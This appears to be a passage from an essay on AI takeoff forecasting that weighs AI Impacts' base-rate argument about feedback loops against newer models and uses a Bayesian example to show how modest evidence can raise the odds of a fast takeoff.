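A forecaster could set aside the details of each loop and ask how often feedback loops change the world. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, observes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast and far enough to become a dominant force. It concludes that expecting AI's loop to be exceptional requires a strong reason beyond the loop's existence.

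AI Impacts mainly asks whether AI will jump far ahead of its past trend in one step. It acknowledges that a feedback loop wouldn't strictly do this, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But a fast enough loop would look much the same to people living through it. AI Impacts says the argument for an intelligence explosion could become strong if someone found a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models of the current relationships pointed to very fast growth.

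Some models now suggest that, including the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. The models' inputs are uncertain, so they only partly meet the condition, but the base rate deserves less weight than it did in 2018.

Feedback loops in general are also a problematic reference class for AI's impact. A raindrop and a nuclear explosion both grow by many orders of magnitude before they stop, and the world afterwards is mostly as it was. The kind of thing that grows limits their effect. The same proportional growth in the ability to do research would have much larger consequences, so the modest impact of most loops is weak evidence about the impact of AI's loops.

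The answer depends heavily on which loops a forecaster counts. Most feedback loops are weak and never come near the threshold, so counting all of them makes AI's loop look harmless. If the forecaster counts only loops in which knowledge helps produce more knowledge, there is one main example, the growth of human population and technology, and it did come to dominate the planet. One case can't supply a reliable base rate. This one also took thousands of years, so it is equally good evidence that such a loop can be powerful and still slow enough for people to adapt to.

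Even when the base rate is low, fairly modest evidence can raise the probability considerably. Suppose one feedback loop in a thousand becomes dominant, and the measurements of AI's loop are 100 times as likely for a loop of that kind as for an ordinary one. The probability then rises from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. It is debatable whether present measurements are nearly that informative, because a loop about to hit a bottleneck might also show an L of about 0.5 that appears to be rising. The low base rate is a good reason to demand evidence before predicting a takeoff, but it is little help in estimating the speed of one that does begin. That estimate depends on how the loops that crossed the threshold behaved, and they range from a reactor that Fermi could hold steady by hand to a population that grew for two millennia.
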